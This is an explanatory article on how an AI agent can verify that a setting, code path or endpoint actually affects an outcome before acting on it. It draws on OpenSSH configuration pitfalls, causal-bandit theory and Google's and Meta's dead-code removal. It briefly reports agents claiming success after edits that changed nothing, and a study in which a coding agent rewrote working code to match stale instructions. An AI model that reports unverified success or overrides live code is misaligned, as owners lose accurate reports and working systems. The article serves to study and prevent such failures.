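# Verifying that an intervention point is live before an AI agent acts on it

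## What makes an intervention point live, and two ways to be wrong about it

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, running commands or editing files. The software around the model, called a harness, provides these tools, runs the actions the model chooses and returns the results. Such agents repair programs, change server settings and send requests to online services, and each job involves choosing where to act. An intervention point is any part of the environment that an agent can change to bring about a result, such as a function (a named piece of a program), a setting or an endpoint (an address where a service takes requests from other programs).

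An intervention point is live if changing it would, under present conditions, change the outcome in question; otherwise it is inert. For example, one light switch may work the lamp while another, left over from earlier wiring, looks and clicks the same but does nothing. To test which kind it has found, an agent can run a probe, a step that checks whether the point is live and does not itself advance the task. A read-only probe inspects without changing anything, like tracing the cable. A sentinel change is a small, harmless, reversible change made only to see whether its effect appears where expected, like flicking the switch and watching the lamp. If no effect appears, the probe has given a null result, which may mean that the switch is inert or that the bulb has blown.

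Evidence on whether agents check that an intervention point is live, and on what happens when they don't, comes from several kinds of sources, including causal theory, software engineering, benchmarks and accident reports. The sections below are organized by kind of evidence.

### An edit that succeeds and changes nothing

Suppose the owner of a Linux server asks an agent to disable password logins. People usually log in to such servers remotely over SSH, an encrypted connection. OpenSSH's sshd, the standard server program, can accept either a password or a cryptographic key stored on the user's computer. Disabling passwords is routine security work because attackers can guess them. The agent opens the main settings file, /etc/ssh/sshd_config, changes PasswordAuthentication from "yes" to "no" and restarts sshd. No command returns an error, and the agent reports that the server is secured.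 Passwords still work because a second file, which sshd reads earlier, contains the line "PasswordAuthentication yes".

This is a silent failure: an action reports success, or reports nothing, but does not have its intended effect. The rule behind it is in the first paragraph of OpenBSD's *sshd_config*, the manual page for the settings file: "for each keyword, the first obtained value will be used". Many people would expect a later line to override an earlier one. One of them filed *sshd overrides … apply in reverse lexographic order* on Launchpad, the bug tracker for the Linux distribution Ubuntu. The reporter put contradictory values for administrator logins into two files, numbered 40 and 50, and tried to log in with a password. The value in file 40 took effect even when the two values were swapped. The packager replied that this was intentional and documented, and "arguably counter-intuitive".

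The second file usually comes from whoever assembled the system. The developer Tucker (2021) pointed out in *PasswordAuthentication is no, but still accepts password* that the OpenSSH team's default settings file contains no instruction to read further files. Linux distributions add one. According to Debian's *sshd_config*, that distribution puts the instruction at the start of the main file, so anything in the extra files overrides what follows. Even an agent that knows OpenSSH well therefore has to look at a particular server to tell whether it has the problem.

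Exactly this case appears in Launchpad's *cloud-init enables ssh password auth in an unexpected config file* (2024), where a user complained that a fresh installation of Ubuntu Server 24.04 came with an extra file whose single line enabled SSH password authentication, so that "no" in the main file "does nothing". Ubuntu responded by expanding the comments in the main file, which helps an administrator or agent that reads them. The hosting company BinaryLane has a help page for customers whose edits are overridden by a file that the company installs.

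Software that writes settings can make the same mistake. The extra file on Ubuntu comes from cloud-init, a program that configures new servers, and a participant in the Launchpad discussion conceded that cloud-init does not check whether another file supersedes its own. In an earlier case, Launchpad's *cloud-init cloud-config for ssh broken in jammy*, an instruction to cloud-init to enable password logins stopped working because Ubuntu's image builders had numbered a file 10 when it should have been 60.

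### Four questions about one setting

Whether the agent's edit works depends on four separate things:

1. Does sshd read the file?
2. Does the file's value win over other values for the same option?
3. Has the running program reloaded its settings since the edit?
4. Does the setting control the outcome?

In the example the value loses to another file, but the edit could have failed at any of the four.

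*sshd(8)*, the program's manual page, describes an option that lets an administrator start sshd with a different settings file. The usual file may then have no effect, even though it is still in place. Debian also has sshd read only the extra settings files whose names end in ".conf", so sshd ignores a correct setting in a file with any other ending.

The value sshd uses depends on more than the order of the files. Options on the command line that started sshd override the files. A settings file can also contain conditional blocks that override the general settings for particular users or network addresses, so a "no" can apply to nearly everyone but not to one account. For a few options, such as the list of users who may log in, repeated lines add to each other, according to OpenBSD's documentation.

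Reloading matters because sshd reads its configuration files only when it starts or receives a reload signal, and it keeps using the old values until then. To reload, sshd restarts itself with the same options as before, so a command-line override still applies afterward.

One command partly answers these questions. `sshd -T` reads the configuration files, combines them and prints the result, and BinaryLane tells its customers to run it after every change. *sshd(8)* uses the term "effective configuration" for this output. In the stricter sense, effective configuration means the settings a running program is using after all files, overrides and defaults are combined. The two can differ because the command starts a fresh copy of sshd, which reads the files as they are now. It can print "no" while the server that answers connections still uses "yes", either because nobody has reloaded that server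 or because it was started with other options.

The fourth question is the easiest to overlook. PasswordAuthentication controls only sshd's built-in password check, so people may still be able to log in with a password when it is off, as a commenter explained in FreeBSD's *sshd allows password logins when "PasswordAuthentication no" is set*. Another method, keyboard-interactive login, sends the user prompts to answer, and a prompt may simply ask for the password. This method has its own option, KbdInteractiveAuthentication, which is on by default. On many Linux systems, sshd passes the user's reply to PAM (Pluggable Authentication Modules), a common framework for checking logins. *sshd_config(5)*, the Linux edition of the manual, notes that keyboard-interactive login through PAM usually does the same job as password login.

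Varela Colominas (2024), in *net-misc/openssh-9.7_p1-r6 USE=pam allows "PasswordAuthentication" despite disabled*, described a Gentoo Linux server that stayed open to a weak password "for the better part of a year" even though PasswordAuthentication was set to "no", which had worked on most earlier machines. Debian turns keyboard-interactive login off by default, so that one option would have been enough there, provided its value took effect. Even setting both options to "no" may not block passwords. Gabriel (2026), in *KbdInteractiveAuthentication Config OpenSSH-8.0p1-27.el8_10*, did so on an older version of OpenSSH and reported that keyboard-interactive login stayed on and still let passwords through.

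Instructions for agents can leave out half of this. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) reproduces a skill, a set of written instructions for one type of job, that covers changes to SSH settings. The agent edits the setting, reloads the service, and checks the returned status after each operation. If the reload fails, the agent must not claim to have finished. But the skill counts the job as complete once both operations succeed, and they can succeed even if another file overrides the new value or another login method still accepts passwords. On the server in the example, an agent could therefore follow every step and still file a false report.

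*SHIELDS* (Hamara, Horne and colleagues, 2026) builds a check into the harness of a system that uses several agents to bring Linux servers into line with a US defence security checklist. After each fix, a separate scanner tests again for the weakness. If the scan fails, the agent gets the result and tries again, for up to three attempts. The scan tests a postcondition, a statement about the environment that must be true after an action if the action worked. At best the system fixed 73% of the findings. It also set some findings aside as too dangerous to automate, so the remaining 27% can't be read as the share of edits that had no effect. A scan can also miss a weakness if its rule is too narrow. One that checked only PasswordAuthentication would have passed the Gentoo server.

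### Common kinds of inert point

The overridden line in the OpenSSH file belongs to one of several kinds of inert point that agents meet:

- Dead code is a part of a program that nothing calls or runs, so an edit there has no effect on what the program does.
- A deprecated endpoint is an address that the owners of a service have replaced or are retiring, and it may go on answering requests after the product has stopped depending on it.
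- A shadowed setting loses to another setting of the same name that takes precedence. Shadowing also occurs between files and between modules, the units from which programmers assemble a program.
- A stale bug report describes a fault that somebody has already repaired, so the change it asks for has nothing left to fix.

Stale text can also lead an agent to change a live point. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), two coding agents worked on 40 software projects with instruction files that conflicted with the existing code. Codex CLI rewrote the code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs. When the experimenters restored the projects' original tests, the tests failed in 17 of those 20 runs. The other agent, Claude Code, never rewrote existing code, and Codex CLI stopped doing so once the experimenters added one sentence of guidance.

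### The two errors

An agent that mistakes an inert point for a live one wastes some effort, usually not much, and then falsely reports success, which tends to do more harm. The owner of the server in the example has no reason to look again, because nothing has broken and legitimate users log in as before, so an attacker may be the first to notice that the change had no effect.

The useless edit also stays in place. If somebody later deletes the file that overrides it, the "no" in the main file takes effect at the next reload. This may happen months after the agent's task, and anyone who still relies on a password will have trouble working out why it stopped working.

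The agent can also believe that a live point is inert, or that its effects stay inside a test system when they reach a real one. This error causes damage. An agent told to tidy the same server might mistake the extra settings file for an installation leftover and delete it. After a reload, everyone without a key is locked out. If that includes the owner, they need another way in, such as BinaryLane's rescue console. The incident reports in a later section involve errors of this kind.

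Guarding against one error can make the other more likely. Changing a setting and watching what happens helps show whether it does anything, but that is a bad idea if something important might depend on it.

Both errors are easier to make because a point that is inert for one outcome can be live for another. Suppose the agent has turned off both password login and keyboard-interactive login, and both changes have taken effect. The option UsePAM, which connects sshd to PAM, no longer affects whether passwords work, so an agent might remove it as clutter. But with UsePAM on, PAM also processes the account and session for every login, including logins by key (*sshd_config(5)*), and removing the option would turn that off.

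An agent can also test the wrong outcome. When a customer selects a key for a new server, BinaryLane disables SSH password logins for root, the administrator account, but leaves them on for any other account the customer creates. If an agent edited the main file and then tried to log in as root with a password, the server would refuse, just as it would have before the edit, and the agent might conclude that its edit had worked.

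## Theory: what a probe can show and when it is worth its cost

### Observing and intervening

An agent that surveys a company's servers might find that those with "PasswordAuthentication no" in the main file nearly always refuse passwords, and conclude that writing "no" there turns passwords off. But administrators careful enough to write "no" may also delete the extra file that overrides it. On a server where that file remains, the same edit does nothing.

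The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this difference. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of an outcome Y among cases where X happens to have the value x. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y when someone sets X to x, regardless of the value it would otherwise have had. The do-operator replaces the process that normally determines X with a fixed value and leaves all other processes unchanged.

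The two probabilities can rank two actions in opposite orders. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) gives the example of a clinic with two treatments. Its physicians give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients, who never recover under either treatment, and treatment 1 to everyone else. For one value of the example's free parameter, the clinic's records show a 25% recovery rate for treatment 1 and zero for treatment 0. But if the clinic gave everyone the same treatment, 40% would recover on treatment 0 and only 20% on treatment 1.

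A sentinel change is an intervention, while a read-only probe only observes. But instead of collecting statistics, an agent on a computer can often observe the mechanism itself, by reading source code or a manual page, and work out what an intervention would do.

### Paths and overrides

A causal graph is a drawing of which things can influence which. This one describes the OpenSSH server, on the assumption that somebody reloads sshd after every edit:

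```
main file                   →  value sshd uses
extra file                  →  value sshd uses
value sshd uses             →  password login works
keyboard-interactive login  →  password login works
```

A point can be live only if a directed path, a chain of arrows that all point the same way, runs from it to the outcome. The text of the server's welcome message has no such path to password login, so changing it will not keep anyone out. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) includes the general proof that without such a path, changing the point does not change the outcome, whatever the state of the factors outside the graph.

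The main file does have a path, but its "no" still has no effect, because a path is necessary but not sufficient. The graph leaves out the rule that the extra file's value overrides the main file's. If somebody deletes the overriding value, the main file becomes live, although the arrows stay the same. Park and Lee point out that, in general, an arrow stands for a possible influence. A causal graph's firm claims are its missing arrows, which mean that one thing cannot directly affect another.

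An agent can therefore show that a point is inert by tracing every connection and finding no path to the outcome, but overlooking one arrow, such as an unnoticed file or caller, can invalidate that conclusion. Finding a path doesn't prove that the point is live. If the agent makes a sentinel change and the outcome responds, that is good evidence that the point is live, even if the agent doesn't know how the change affected the outcome. If the outcome doesn't respond, the point may still be live.

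### Where to intervene

An agent can often intervene on any combination of several candidate points. *Structural Causal Bandits* (Lee and Bareinboim, 2018) studies which combinations are worth trying. It builds on the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown average rewards. In the paper's version, an action sets some of the variables in a causal graph to chosen values. The agent knows the graph but not the formulas that relate the variables.

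Their central definition is the minimal intervention set, a set of variables for which intervening on any smaller subset would not give the same average reward in every system that fits the graph. A set is minimal if each variable in it has a directed path to the reward that avoids the others.

Park and Lee work through an example with three variables, X1 → X2 → Y, where Y is the reward and each variable is 0 or 1. A hidden random bit affects both X2 and Y. The equations are those of a simple cipher, in which X1 is the original message, the hidden bit is the key, X2 is the encrypted message and Y is the message after decryption. The agent has nine possible actions: do nothing, set X1 (two ways), set X2 (two ways) or set both (four ways).

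The graph alone rules out five of them. X1 can affect Y only through X2, so once the agent has fixed X2, setting X1 as well adds nothing. This makes the four actions that set both variables redundant. The fifth is doing nothing. Because X1 and Y have no hidden common cause, the average reward from doing nothing is a mixture of the average rewards from setting X1 to 0 and setting it to 1, so it can't beat the better of the two.

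Choosing among the remaining four actions requires knowing the equations or running some experiments. Setting X1 to 1 always gives a reward of 1, while setting X2, the variable closest to the outcome, does so only half the time, because overwriting an encrypted message without the key gives a random result.

An override is an intervention that somebody else has already made. When an administrator starts sshd with a command-line option that fixes the password setting, the two configuration files no longer affect that setting, however the agent edits them, just as X1 no longer has an effect once X2 is fixed.

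Lee and Bareinboim tested these reductions in simulation. The largest of their three systems had 243 possible actions. Restricting the agent to minimal intervention sets left 75, and removing sets that could never be the best choice left 16. They measured regret, the total reward lost compared with always taking the best action. After 10,000 rounds with one standard learning method, regret was about 1,470 with all 243 actions, 470 with 75 and 90 with 16. An agent that always set every variable had the highest regret, about 2,780, because the best action was to set only two variables and leave the rest alone.

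Hidden common causes make it risky to change every variable. *Graph Learning Is Suboptimal in Causal Bandits* (2025) includes a proof that, without them, at least one of the best actions always sets as many variables as the rules allow. With them, the best action can be to change nothing. In one of Lee and Bareinboim's examples, an automatic process keeps a variable matched to a hidden condition, and the reward is always 1. If the agent fixes that variable at either of its two values, the average reward falls to one half. So an intervention point can be live even though changing it lowers the reward.

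These results help an agent rule points out, but they don't confirm that a point is live. Any variable with a path to the reward counts as a minimal intervention set by itself. That includes the overridden line in the OpenSSH file, because it would matter in some system with the same graph. The simulated agents also had a correct graph and thousands of attempts, while an agent working on somebody's server has neither.

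Park and Lee later extend the method to graphs that are only partly known, where the agent knows which variables are connected but not always which way the arrows point. The agent can still identify some redundant interventions. For example, if X is connected to Y only through Z, setting X in addition to Z can be pointless whichever way the arrows run. The paper also corrects errors in its earlier published version and gives a counterexample to one of that version's theorems, so even specialists find these conditions hard to get right. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the definition for only the variables the agent can change, which suits an agent with limited permissions.

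*Multi-Objective Causal Bandits* (2026) replaces the single reward with several. The test for minimal sets is the same, except that a variable now needs a path to at least one of the rewards. This corresponds to the UsePAM example, where an option that no longer affected password logins still mattered for login sessions. Adding an outcome that the owner cares about can lengthen the list of points that matter but never shorten it.

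### The value of control and of information

Everitt and colleagues analyzed the question from the decision-maker's perspective using causal influence diagrams. These are causal graphs with special nodes for decisions and for the utility that the decision-maker wants to maximize. A variable has positive value of control if the decision-maker could increase its expected utility by also choosing how that variable behaves. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) quotes an older description of value of control as the most that a decision-maker should pay a "hypothetical wizard" to control the variable.

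A variable can have positive value of control if and only if a directed path runs from it to the utility after removing from the diagram any observation that could not help the decision-maker. As with minimal sets, "can" means that some system with this diagram gives the variable positive value of control, though the system at hand may not.

A variable can be worth controlling even if an agent cannot change it. *Agent Incentives* gives the example of a system that recommends posts and earns utility from clicks. The user's prior opinions have value of control because they affect clicks, but the system cannot change them. Everitt and colleagues therefore define a narrower concept, the instrumental control incentive, which requires a path from the decision to the variable and from the variable to the utility. An agent's edit can fail on either part of this path. It may change a copy of a file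 that never reaches the server, or it may reach the server and be overridden.

A setting can also affect the utility through the agent's later decisions. For example, making sshd write more detailed logs doesn't change who can log in, but it may still have value of control because better logs can lead the agent to a better next step.

A related concept is value of information, which a variable has if learning it before deciding could raise the decision-maker's expected utility. A probe is useless if the agent would do the same thing whatever the result. For example, an agent gains nothing from making a sentinel change if it carries out its planned edit even when no effect appears. Everitt and colleagues treat a single decision. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) gives a complete graphical test for several decisions in a row, which is closer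 to what agents face.

These diagrams can't rank one useful probe above another, because they leave out how strong each influence is. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the diagrams require knowing the causal relationships in advance and are poorly suited to relationships that change over time. The last limitation matters especially for live points, since a reload or a deleted file can make an inert setting live.

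### What a capable agent must know

The results so far describe how an agent could use a causal graph. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of everything upstream of its utility if it makes good decisions under a wide range of changes to its environment. The proof assumes that the agent knows which change has occurred and gets no chance to retrain.

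The proof shows how to extract the model from the agent's decisions. An observer blends two changes to the environment in varying proportions and notes the blend at which the agent switches decisions. This switching point depends on the probabilities that govern the environment. With enough switching points, the observer can work out which variables influence which, and how strongly. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the recovered model is slightly wrong and may miss weak influences.

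The theorem also implies that an agent with an incomplete model will fail somewhere. Suppose an agent treats the main file as the only thing that decides whether passwords work. It can do well on every server without an extra file, but it must go wrong on some server that has one, however well it does on the others.

The theorem has several assumptions:

- The agent does well under all the changes in a broad class, which can affect any variable in the environment.
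- The best decision depends on the state of the environment.
- The agent's decision doesn't alter the environment on its way to affecting the utility.
- The environment isn't one of the rare, finely balanced cases in which a variable influences the utility but never its average.

The third assumption excludes most agents that edit files, since they work by changing their environment. Richens and Everitt expected this assumption could be dropped. In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) proved a version of the result without it.

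Other work studies agents that can reach many different goals in one environment. *General agents contain world models* (2025) shows that if such an agent is sufficiently competent, observes everything and acts without randomness, an observer can use its choices to recover a model of how the environment responds to actions. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) has a similar theorem for partial models and agents that are competent across a given range of tasks.

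*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that the agent does well on average. In the proof, the agent bets on one of two predictions, for example that an action will produce a certain result at most three times in ten attempts, or more than three times. It then makes the attempts. When one prediction is clearly more likely, an agent that often bets on the other must score badly, so a good score implies that the agent's choices reflect the true probabilities. The longer the series of attempts, the more accurate the implied model. An agent can succeed at single-step goals without an accurate model.

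Two exceptions in this literature apply directly to inert points. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the earlier theorem to agents that act partly at random and observe only part of their environment. But if every state of the environment looks the same to the agent, its best choices don't depend on how the environment works, so nobody can recover a model of the environment from those choices. An agent that receives the same "success" message after a useful edit and a useless one has a milder form of this problem. The second exception is Nayebi's point that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must draw distinctions "never tested by the goals". If an agent's training tasks never included a plausible setting that did nothing, these theorems give no reason to expect it to tell such a setting from a live one.

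These results also do not show how any particular agent behaves. They show that if an agent is robust enough, its decisions contain a causal model, but whether a given language model is that robust has to be tested by experiment. Even if it is, the results imply only that an observer could extract the causal model from its decisions. The agent might have this knowledge and still not run a probe before a particular edit.

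### A worked example of when to probe

Whether a probe is worth running depends on how likely the intervention point is to be inert, how reliable the probe is and how much harm a mistake would do. In an invented example, an agent has found a setting that has a 70% chance of being live. It can run a probe that shows an effect in 90% of cases where the setting is live and in 5% of cases where it is inert. The 5% covers coincidences, such as a login that would have failed anyway.

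The probe takes 1 unit of work, which could be a minute. If the agent sees an effect, it makes the edit. If it gets a null result, it searches further, which takes another 5 units and, by assumption, always leads to the right point. An inert edit that nobody notices counts as a loss of 100 units.

| Case | Chance | What the agent does | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live, effect seen | 63% | Makes an edit that works | 1 |
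| Live, null result | 7% | Searches further | 6 |
| Inert, effect seen | 1.5% | Makes an edit that does nothing | 101 |
| Inert, null result | 28.5% | Searches further | 6 |

An effect appears in 64.5% of all cases, and the setting is live in about 98% of those (63 / 64.5). A null result appears in the other 35.5%, and the setting is live in about 20% of those (7 / 35.5). A null result thus lowers the chance that the setting is live from 70% to about 20%, but concluding that the setting is not live would still be wrong about one time in five.

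The agent that probes has an average loss of about 4.3, weighting each outcome by its probability. An agent that edits at once has a 30% chance of losing 100, so its average loss is 30. If the probability that the setting is inert is q, the average loss is 1.5 + 9.25q with a probe and 100q without one, so probing gives the lower average loss when q is above about 1.7%.

The agent could also skip the probe and go straight to the full search. That always costs 5, slightly more than the average of 4.3 with probing, and it becomes the lowest-cost option once the chance that the point is inert passes about 38%. Most of the saving over the careless agent therefore depends on having a low-cost search that always works. If the search failed to find the right point in one out of five inert cases, and nobody noticed, the average cost of probing would rise to about 10.

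The cost of an unnoticed failure matters even more. If it were 10 instead of 100, probing would cost 2.9 on average and editing immediately would cost 3.0, so probing would gain almost nothing. Probing is most worthwhile where a false report of success would go undetected for a long time, as it could on the server that still accepts passwords. The example also assumes that the probe is harmless.

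The starting figure of 70% and the probe's two error rates have to come from experience rather than theory, such as a count of how often the first plausible setting turned out to be the right one in similar jobs. An agent's own confidence is a poor substitute unless somebody has checked it against results. The decision to probe doesn't require much precision, because with these costs an agent would have to be more than 98% sure that the setting was live before it made sense to skip the probe.

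### Why null results mislead

In the example, the probe missed a live setting one time in ten. Real probes miss live points for several reasons, some of which make a miss almost certain.

A live intervention point can give a null result because a backup produces the same effect. An OpenSSH server accepts a password if either the built-in check or keyboard-interactive login accepts it. While both are on, turning off either one changes nothing, so an agent that tests them one at a time gets two null results, even though turning off both would stop password logins. Likewise, a computer with two power supplies keeps running until both are unplugged. An agent that took each null result as proof that the part was inert, and removed both parts, would cause a failure that neither test had predicted.

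An intervention point may also depend on a condition that doesn't currently hold. A block of sshd settings that applies to a single user has no effect on a test login by anyone else, and code that runs at the end of the month looks dead on the tenth. *Multi-Objective Causal Bandits* uses this pattern in a proof about a hypothetical system where each variable passes on a signal only if all its inputs are set to 1. A change at the start of the chain affects the reward only after the other inputs along the way have been set to 1, so a probe that changes only one variable would miss the connection.

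A probe can miss the effect of changing the right point if the agent checks too early, because of a delay or a cache. Until somebody reloads sshd, a correct edit to its configuration looks the same as one that will never have an effect. A cache, a store of recent answers that a program reuses to save time, can keep returning the old result after the underlying value has changed.

Finally, an agent may measure a quantity that stays the same even when the intervention has an effect. Richens and Everitt mention a variable that changes the spread of the utility but not its average. A timeout setting could behave like this if it made a few requests much slower and the rest slightly faster. The cipher is a more extreme case. Flipping the encrypted bit always flips the decrypted bit, but over many occasions the decrypted bit averages one half whichever value the encrypted bit is given. An agent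 that compared averages would wrongly call the point inert. Nayebi proves a related limit. Even knowing the exact probability of each result after each action, an agent can't, in general, determine what would have happened on the same occasion after a different action.

Repeating a probe helps only if its errors are independent. In the worked example, a second null result would lower the chance that the setting is live from 20% to about 2.5% if the errors were independent. But if a cache hid the effect the first time, it will probably hide it again a minute later, so the second result adds almost nothing. A different kind of probe is more informative, and so is trying the same probe on a point already known to be live, to check that it can detect an effect at all.

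How much certainty the agent needs depends on what it plans to do next. After one null result, an 80% chance that the setting is inert is ample reason to look elsewhere, since the search means a loss of 5 and trusting the setting means an expected loss of 80. If the agent plans to delete the setting, the remaining 20% is the chance of removing something live, so deletion makes sense only if the damage from removing a live setting is less than about four times the benefit of removing an inert one. That benefit is usually small, and deleting a live setting can lock every user out of a server.

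## Engineering practice: how developers tell live code, endpoints and settings from dead ones

Developers had to tell live components from dead ones long before AI agents did, usually when they wanted to delete something. Their techniques differ in what they reveal and how much they can disrupt. Switching off a service can stop someone's work, which reading source code doesn't do, so it makes sense to observe first and change things only if doubt remains.

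### Techniques that observe

A call graph maps which functions in a program call which others. Reachability analysis starts at the points where the program begins running and follows the graph. Any function it never reaches is probably dead. The analysis can't break anything, but it misses calls that the program puts together while running, such as a call to a function whose name the program reads from a text file. It also counts a function as reachable even if the only call to that function depends on a condition that never holds.

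Without checking which code is reachable, even careful readers can mistake dead code for live code. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, examined about 615,000 lines that the social network X had published from its recommendation system. They worked backwards from the code that assembles a user's timeline and set aside anything the timeline could not reach. They found 13 places where live code depended on something X had left out, such as a model or a list of labels. The release also contained code from 2023 that the 2025 system no longer reaches. Without the reachability check, 36 references to parameters in that older code would have looked like further gaps.

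Coverage tools record which lines of a program run during its tests, and tracing records which functions run while the program handles a particular request. *Code coverage at Google* (Ivankovic, Just and Fraser, 2019) reports that Google computed coverage for a billion lines of code every day. Both techniques find code that runs, including code that a call graph misses, but they miss code that runs only in situations the tests or the traced request didn't include. A line can also run without affecting the outcome. Recording slows the program, which can matter on a busy service.

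Usage logs record real use over weeks or months. If no log exists, a developer can create one. *Strategic Code Deletion*, a set of slides by the software consultant Michael Feathers, shows how to add a call that records a marker to code suspected of being dead, then check periodically whether the marker has appeared. Logs can reveal users whom nobody knew about. They miss anything that happens less often than the period they cover, such as a yearly report, and anything that runs where nothing is logged. Like tracing, logging slows the program somewhat.

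Many programs can print their effective configuration, or an approximation computed from files, as `sshd -T` does. The output reveals overridden settings without the reader having to know the precedence rules, but it doesn't show whether a setting controls the outcome. The main danger is that the output may include passwords, which an agent would copy into its own records.

### Techniques that change something

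A developer can check whether a file is in use by making a sentinel change, such as adding an odd word to an error message, and then triggering the error. If the word appears, the file is live, even if the call graph suggests otherwise. If the word doesn't appear, the file may still be live. A sentinel change should be harmless, but real users may see it, and the developer may forget to remove it.

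Mutation testing automates a similar idea. A tool makes a small change to the code, such as deleting a line, and runs the tests again. If a test fails, the line affects something that the tests check. If every test passes, either the line has no effect or no test checks that effect. The second explanation is common enough that developers use mutation testing mainly to find weak tests. The method is safe as long as the changed copy never leaves the test environment.

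A dry run shows what an operation would do without carrying it out. For example, a deletion command might list the files it would remove, so a developer who expected four files and sees 4,000 can catch the wrong target before anything is deleted. But the list shows only the operation's direct effects, not that a program will crash an hour later because one of the files is missing. A dry run can also cause damage if the tool supports the option for only some of its steps, because the other steps run for real.

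In a gradual rollout, developers apply a change to one server or a small share of users, often called a canary, compare the results with the rest, and then expand it. This tests the change under real conditions and limits any damage to that first group. The test can miss problems that are too rare to show up in a small sample or that begin only when every server has changed.

Finally, developers can switch something off and wait to see who complains, which some call a scream test. This finds dependencies that appear in no document, log or call graph, but it breaks whatever those dependencies support. Silence is weak evidence that nothing depends on it if the users run their job once a month or don't know whom to tell. Switching off is still much safer than deleting, because the owner can restore the service in minutes. If an agent runs the test, its task may be over before the first complaint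 arrives.

### Three techniques on the OpenSSH server

Suppose an agent has to turn off password logins on a server it has never seen. It can start with the usage log, where sshd normally records the user and the method, such as a password or a key, for each successful login. If a backup program has logged in with a password every night for three months, that program needs a key before the agent makes the change. The log may not show every dependency, since an administrator may keep a password for emergencies and not have used it yet.

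The agent can then edit the file and print the configuration with `sshd -T`. Adding the option `-C` with a user name and address makes the command apply the conditional blocks for that user. If the output still contains "passwordauthentication yes", something overrides the edit. Even if the value is "no", the running server may not have loaded it. To test the running server, the agent can reload it and connect without offering a password or a key. The server will refuse and list the login methods it still accepts. If the list includes "password" or "keyboard-interactive", the job is probably unfinished.

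A sentinel change helps the agent find out why. The Banner option makes sshd display text before login. The agent adds a harmless banner to the general part of the file it edited, reloads sshd and connects again. If the text appears, the running server has read that file since the edit, so the cause is more likely to be another file that overrides the password setting. If the text doesn't appear, the server may be using a different file or may not have reloaded, although another file might also have set a banner first. The agent should keep an existing session open throughout, in case a mistake locks it out.

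### Dead-code removal at Google

The largest tests of these techniques come from companies that delete dead code automatically. Google's system, Sensenmann, combines a static signal with a runtime one, according to a post on Google's testing blog (Norman, 2023).

The static signal comes from Google's build system, which records which programs use which libraries, the shared code that programs are built from. A library that no program uses is a candidate for deletion. But companies also accumulate programs that nobody runs, such as tools for moving data out of a system that no longer exists, and the libraries these programs use still appear to be in use. Google therefore logs each run of its internal programs. If a program has not run for a long time, Sensenmann proposes deleting it, along with any library that only dead programs use.

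Tests make it harder to tell whether code is live, because Google's testing infrastructure runs every test automatically, including tests of libraries that no real program uses. If those runs counted as use, Sensenmann could delete only untested code. It therefore keeps or deletes a library and its test together, pairing them by the similarity of their names. This pairing sometimes fails. One test may check two libraries, such as a compressor and a decompressor, while another may use a library only as a helper. The dependency graph is identical in both cases, although the right decision differs, and Norman described the first case as unsolved.

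An agent that relies on test coverage has the same problem, because a function with a thorough test looks live in a coverage report even if the product stopped calling it years ago.

Sensenmann sends each proposed deletion to human reviewers with an explanation. Engineers can put code on a blocklist if it exists only as an example or runs where Google can't log it. By 2023 the system was submitting more than 1,000 deletions a week and had removed nearly 5% of all C++ code at Google. Norman gave no error rate but said feedback from engineers was more often negative than positive.

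### Dead-code and data removal at Meta

Meta's *Automating dead code cleanup* (2023) describes the company's Systematic Code and Asset Removal Framework (SCARF), which combines a dependency graph built from Meta's compilers with runtime information, such as logs of which endpoints receive requests. In one example, a program chooses which code to run by looking up the requested web address in a table. The code for "/photos/" has an entry in the table, so a language-level graph can't show whether anyone uses it. If the logs show that nobody ever requests "/photos/", SCARF can remove both the entry and the code.

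An earlier version of the analysis checked each piece of code separately for references to it. It missed groups of dead functions that call one another, because each function appeared to be in use. Analyzing the whole graph of references increased the amount of dead code removed from one of Meta's largest codebases by nearly 50%.

SCARF also searches for the names of code and data as plain text, because some programs call functions or open database tables by name. A match blocks deletion even if it is a coincidence. Meta accepts that this leaves some dead code in place, because it considers deleting live code a worse error.

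Over five years, the system deleted more than 100 million lines of code in over 370,000 change requests. The abstract of *Dead Code Removal at Meta* (2023) instead reports 104 million lines "in the last year alone". Meta's *Automating product deprecation* (2023) uses "the last year" for data removal and "the last five years" for code, so the abstract may have mixed up the two periods.

Engineers review most of the deletions, but in some languages Meta trusts the analysis enough to merge them without human review. When engineers catch a mistake, the cause is typically a kind of indirect reference that SCARF didn't yet cover. Meta says some wrong deletions reached production.

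Deleting data is harder to reverse, so SCARF takes more steps, which Meta's *Automating data removal* (2023) sets out:

1. It checks that no code refers to a type of data and that no production traffic reads it, ignoring reads by backup systems.
2. It notifies the responsible team and waits for objections, but doesn't require an answer.
3. It blocks all reads and writes, so that any program still using the data gets an error.
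4. After a further waiting period, it deletes the data. Backups often remain available for a time.

Meta calls the blocking period a dry run, but programs that need the data do fail during it, so it is really a scream test. In one year SCARF removed 12.8 million types of data from 21 storage systems. It is designed to keep anything doubtful, and a single debugging script that nobody runs is enough to block a deletion. As one would expect from that design, engineers often told the SCARF team that SCARF had classified unused data as in use, and rarely the reverse.

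Technical checks cannot always determine when an endpoint should be removed. If an endpoint of a discontinued product still gets one request a day, it is live for whoever sends that request. Meta calls the timing of its removal a business decision and lets engineers override the usage signal. An agent that found the request in the logs would still need to ask somebody.

These results show that combining static analysis with usage records works on very large codebases, with some errors. The companies that built the systems reported them, and a wrong deletion counts as an error only if somebody notices it. Both companies also have complete dependency graphs and central logs, which an agent working on an unfamiliar server usually lacks.

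### Endpoints on their way out

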